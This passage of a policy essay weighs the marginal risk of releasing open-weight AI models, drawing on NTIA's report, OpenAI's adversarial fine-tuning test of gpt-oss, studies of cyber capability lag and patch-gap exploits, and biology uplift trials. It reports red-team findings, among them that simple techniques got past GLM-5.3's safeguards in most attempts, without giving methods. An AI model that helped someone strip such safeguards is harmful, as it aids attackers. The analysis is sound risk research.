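2. It is greater for these models than for other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models.
3. It comes from future releases and goes beyond what already-released weights make possible. This matters mainly for policies that would restrict weights, since restrictions do little about models people have already downloaded.

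Like Kapoor and colleagues, NTIA found that the marginal risk varied with the type of misuse. It judged that no existing model, open or closed, helped people with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons more than the internet did. It called the marginal risk for cyberattacks unclear, and thought phishing and other ways of tricking people might account for the largest part in the near term. It found that open-weight models had made fake intimate images much easier to produce, though it noted that the widely shared images of Taylor Swift in early 2024 came from a closed model.

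The clearest existing harm came from open-weight image generators, which were outside the formal scope of NTIA's report. The executive order covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and no open-weight image generator was that large.

NTIA concluded that the evidence was not strong enough either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against agreed thresholds, and be ready to act. It also proposed tracking how long open-weight models take to match the leading closed ones, because what closed models can do today gives some warning of what open-weight models will be able to do months or years later.

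NTIA also saw a problem with waiting for evidence. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so they might prove that a model is dangerous only after its release, when nobody can withdraw it. People can get early warning from closed models, but only if they test them and have time to act on the results.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

A developer can reduce this problem by measuring marginal risk before it releases a model. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model, as a skilled attacker with millions of dollars might, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They then compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.

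They also had an absolute standard. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level.

In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on three of OpenAI's four main tests and one point above it on the fourth. It generally beat the other open-weight models, though often only slightly, and its clearest lead was on a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures. In separate tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. In hacking it scored below o3, and none of the models completed a simulated attack on a network without hints.

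OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and agreed that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either area. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model nearly matched it without special training. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

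The comparison probably overstated how much risk gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models in the same way, though an attacker could have made those models more dangerous too. This strengthens the case that the marginal risk was small. But the study could also have missed some of the danger, because most of its tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack and its training data covered only some of the skills an attacker would want. It also applied only part of Kapoor and colleagues' method, since it compared the models' abilities without examining existing defences or how easily defenders could respond.

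Wallace and colleagues warned against looking only at marginal risk. Suppose each new open-weight model scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous abilities, and then becomes the baseline for the next. No single release looks important, but after ten releases the score has risen thirty points. Developers therefore need an absolute limit as well. NTIA had made the related point that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another.

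Developers were still using the idea in late 2026. In November, the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for companies that release weights. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommended the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the best closed models, and lighter checks for those well below them. But they also wrote that most evaluations still did not compare models systematically with such baselines. They based this on the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, not on a new survey.

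## Where the two papers disagree, and the evidence since

Seger et al. and Kapoor et al. agree that nobody can undo a release of weights and that people who download a model can train its safeguards away. Both also expect the balance between attackers and defenders to differ from one use to another. Kapoor et al. cite Shevlane and Dafoe when warning that this balance can be unstable because models improve so quickly. The two papers disagree about what to compare a release with, how defenders can respond, and how much evidence a restriction should require.

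### What to compare a release with

Kapoor and colleagues mostly compared an open-weight model with what attackers could already use. Seger et al. gave no baseline for cyberattacks, but they built on Shevlane and Dafoe, whose whole-field rule implies a different comparison, in which a laboratory cannot take other laboratories' releases as given.

The choice matters because, as Wallace and colleagues warned, a comparison with the present can miss gradual growth in risk. Bengio and colleagues (2025) called this the "boiling frog" problem in the *International AI Safety Report*. They wrote that companies or regulators must first decide how much risk they will tolerate, and then keep that threshold fixed.

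Suppose that ten releases each add 5% to the risk of some kind of attack, and that each becomes part of the baseline for the next. The total after ten releases is

1.05^10 ≈ 1.63

or about 63% more risk than at the start, although no single comparison ever showed more than 5%.

Bengio and colleagues took the objection from *Open Horizons*, which Elizabeth Seger and B. O'Dell wrote for the think tank Demos in 2024. Seger was also the lead author of one of the studies that Kapoor and colleagues had found incomplete. But Bengio and colleagues also cited *Open Horizons* as part of a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk is the right thing to measure, so the objection is a condition on using marginal risk. People from both sides seem to have accepted that condition, since Kapoor, Bommasani and Seger were all in the group that wrote the 2025 report.

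Kapoor and colleagues' method can meet part of the condition because it allows baselines other than the present, including hypothetical ones. An analyst could compare every release with the world before the first of the ten, and would then see the 63%. But Kapoor and colleagues did not say which baseline to use, and the answer probably depends on who is deciding. A developer considering the tenth release cannot withdraw the other nine, so a comparison with the present correctly describes what its own choice would add. A government writing a rule for all ten needs to compare them with the world before the first release.

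The sum also assumes that nothing else changes between releases. Bengio and colleagues noted that better defences could keep the added risk low even as models improve. In the example, defenders would have to remove a little under 5% of the risk after each release to keep it level. The two papers' forecasts differ mainly on whether defenders can do that.

### Whether defenders can keep up

Seger et al. wrote mostly about repairing the model, while Kapoor et al. wrote mostly about protecting the targets of attacks that use it. Open weights make a model much harder to repair, but people can still protect the targets, and open weights may help them do so.

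Kapoor and colleagues were optimistic about software flaws on the assumption that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers, that they would invest in using them, and that the balance between offense and defense would not change dramatically. By late 2026 there was evidence on each assumption.

Some defenders clearly did have better tools. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build working attacks on software by itself. The company gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. One was Mozilla, which fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser that month, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*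 (2026), Mozilla credited both the more capable models and its own better methods for directing them.

The advantage lasts only until a comparable open-weight model appears. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated this delay. AISI tested models on 70 short security tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. Some of the short tasks were within reach of a data analyst, while others suited someone with ten years' experience. The open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from February 2026. On the simulated networks, it matched a closed model from November 2025. AISI put the lag at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

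This study isolates how soon open weights give unmonitored users an ability that closed developers can monitor, but it does not measure harm. AISI's simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the attack, and AISI treated the results from them as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks. It also warned that the lag did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview had made in April.

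Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. In October, the research group Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* placed it 6–7 months behind the closed models. Epoch AI used different tests from AISI, so this does not show that the gap had widened again. The gap also varies by skill. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat two leading closed models at finding known flaws but trailed both at building attacks.

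The closest thing to a direct test of marginal risk came from Z.ai's competitor Anthropic. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) described the model's ability to build attacks as similar to that of Mythos Preview. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. They concluded that the release had significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though they added that defenders could use the model too.

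Their comparison holds for Anthropic's models but not for every closed one. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of general-purpose ways around the safeguards of two other closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GLM-5.3 would add less risk when compared with those two models. However, the developers of Grok and Gemini can still repair them, which is the point Seger et al. stressed.

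Access to the best defensive tools was also uneven. In *AI Openness*, Saini described a growing market in which companies pool the flaws that AI finds, develop fixes privately, and send them first to paying subscribers or approved members. A volunteer who maintains a small software project may have neither the fixes nor the model that found the flaws. An open-weight model could be the best tool available to such volunteers, so withholding weights would also hurt some defenders.

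#### Finding flaws and fixing them

A good tool for finding software flaws does not by itself get them fixed. Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, examined Anthropic's search for flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. The search had turned up 1,587 confirmed serious flaws, and Anthropic had told the projects' maintainers about roughly 530 of them. By 22 May 2026 the maintainers had patched 75. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not design fixes fast enough.

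Only about one in seven of the reported flaws therefore had a fix, which casts some doubt on the assumption that defenders will invest enough to keep up. A closed model found the flaws, so the figures are not evidence about open weights in particular. But an attacker with a similar open-weight model might independently find any of the unfixed flaws.

When an open-source project publishes a fix, it can also help attackers, who can study the fix to learn what was wrong and exploit the flaw until users receive the update. Security researchers call this period the patch gap. Exploiting a flaw in that time used to require scarce expertise.

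In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, a study for Epoch AI, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox. They gave it up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each version came out. The model produced a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The Firefox research cost more than $100,000 in total, but each attack cost about $1,000 once the researchers had built the test environment. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed, at a comparable total cost. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla patched after the researchers reported it.

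The result shows what an attacker could do with an open-weight model, but not how much the open weights add. Anthropic had already found that Mythos Preview could turn 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches into working attacks, and that its public models could also do this, though less often, with their safeguards switched off. The patch gap is therefore a problem with capable models in general. Open weights change who can use such a model and whether anyone can cut them off. None of the companies that hosted GLM-5.3 for the experiment blocked the work, so monitoring would have had to improve to make a difference in this case. Ament and colleagues said they made no claim about how open-weight models would affect the overall balance.

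The study complicates the contrast Seger et al. drew between AI models and ordinary software. Software is still easier to patch than AI models, but a capable model shortens the time developers have to release a patch. Firefox and Chrome now issue updates every week, and Ament and colleagues doubted that this was fast enough. They recommended keeping each fix private until it is ready to ship.

#### Has the balance shifted?

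In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had used an open-weight model to automate the search for software flaws. Hackers were at least interested by June 2026, when a security consultant told Axios that people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's limits (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). These discussions are not evidence of a successful attack.

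In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had been open-weight in April. He pointed to GLM-5.3, which had roughly reached Mythos Preview's level. Its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little public sign that much had changed. He expected more attacks, but as an acceleration of an existing trend.

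A run of critical flaws in widely used software followed, and some people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (30 October 2026), Lambert wrote that he largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expected an expensive and difficult change in how the industry works with software. He still thought that warnings of disaster had been exaggerated, partly because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

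Lambert's test is weak in both directions. A month is a short time, victims do not always know or disclose how attackers got in, and few attacks can be traced to a particular model. The October disclosures do not count against open weights either, because defenders with closed models were finding flaws at the same time. The broader figures are also ambiguous. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious flaws published by notable organisations in June, more than three times the monthly record before the Mythos Preview announcement. The rise could mean that software is becoming more dangerous or that defenders are clearing out old flaws, and it is probably some of both.

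The assumption about better tools has held up best, at least for large organisations with early access, though they are now only months ahead. Investment has not kept up with the number of known flaws. The public evidence on the overall offense-defense balance shows that defenders are under serious strain, but not how much of that strain open weights caused.

### Acting on forecasts or waiting for evidence

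Seger et al. advised caution before there was evidence of danger, which reduces the risk of releasing a harmful model. Kapoor et al. wanted evidence before restrictions, which reduces the risk of restricting models unnecessarily.

The case for acting early is that a developer can't take back a model's weights after releasing them, but can end a delay that proves unnecessary. Delaying release is most useful when tests might reveal the danger in the meantime, or when defenders will use the time to prepare.

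Axios reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. According to the report, Z.ai used the delay to test and strengthen its controls, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. This resembles the staged release that Seger et al. had recommended. But maintainers had taken far longer than two weeks to work through the flaws Anthropic sent them, and Fasano and colleagues still found the released model's safeguards easy to bypass.

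The harm from restricting open models grows with each month of delay. Ben Brooks argued in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) that holding back the best open models because of uncertain risks would leave people dependent on a few firms and make AI systems less trustworthy and less secure. Seger called preventing the concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, as Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reported in October. In 2023, she and her colleagues had doubted that open weights did much to spread control over AI.

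Neither side's preferred rule had become standard practice by 2026, when *Beyond the Binary* compared policies in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom and found no commonly adopted standard for when developers should release advanced models openly. It proposed tiers of openness based on rigorous risk assessment. This would put more of the burden of proof on developers than Kapoor and colleagues wanted, but would not treat every capable model as too dangerous to publish.

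#### The test case of biology

Deciding whether to act on forecasts or wait for evidence is hardest for biological weapons, because a single successful attack could kill many people, and people can't be patched the way software can. In 2023, Seger et al. advised preparing for extreme harm from the next generation of models, and Anthropic thought models might give attackers serious help within two to three years.

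The early studies that Kapoor and colleagues cited gave little support to these fears, but developers' judgements changed in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology. Both companies described these decisions as precautions, and neither had established that its model was that dangerous.

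So the precaution that Seger et al. advised looks reasonable, and Anthropic was about right on when developers would start to worry. But neither classification shows that a real attacker gained much. Both models were closed, and OpenAI's tests placed its open-weight gpt-oss below the High level that August. Open-weight models have since improved. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best ones trailed closed models by about four months in general ability, which would make them more capable than the closed models of mid-2025. However, general ability is only a rough guide to how much a model would help with biology.

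Controlled studies offer more direct evidence. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work using either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and a large benefit.

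The result was very different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those without. The two studies fit Kapoor and colleagues' suspicion that information is not the main obstacle to a biological attack, since models helped novices answer questions but did not clearly help them succeed in the laboratory. Neither study isolates the effect of open weights, and both tested models that were already well behind the best by late 2026.

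Good evidence can be slow to produce. Hong and colleagues ran their trial from June to August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, about eight months after it began. If open-weight models lag closed ones by four months, an open-weight model of similar general ability could be public before the results of such a trial on a closed model were published. Developers can run quicker tests before a release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but those tests mostly measure what a model knows, and the laboratory trial suggests that this is a poor guide to what a novice can do with the model.
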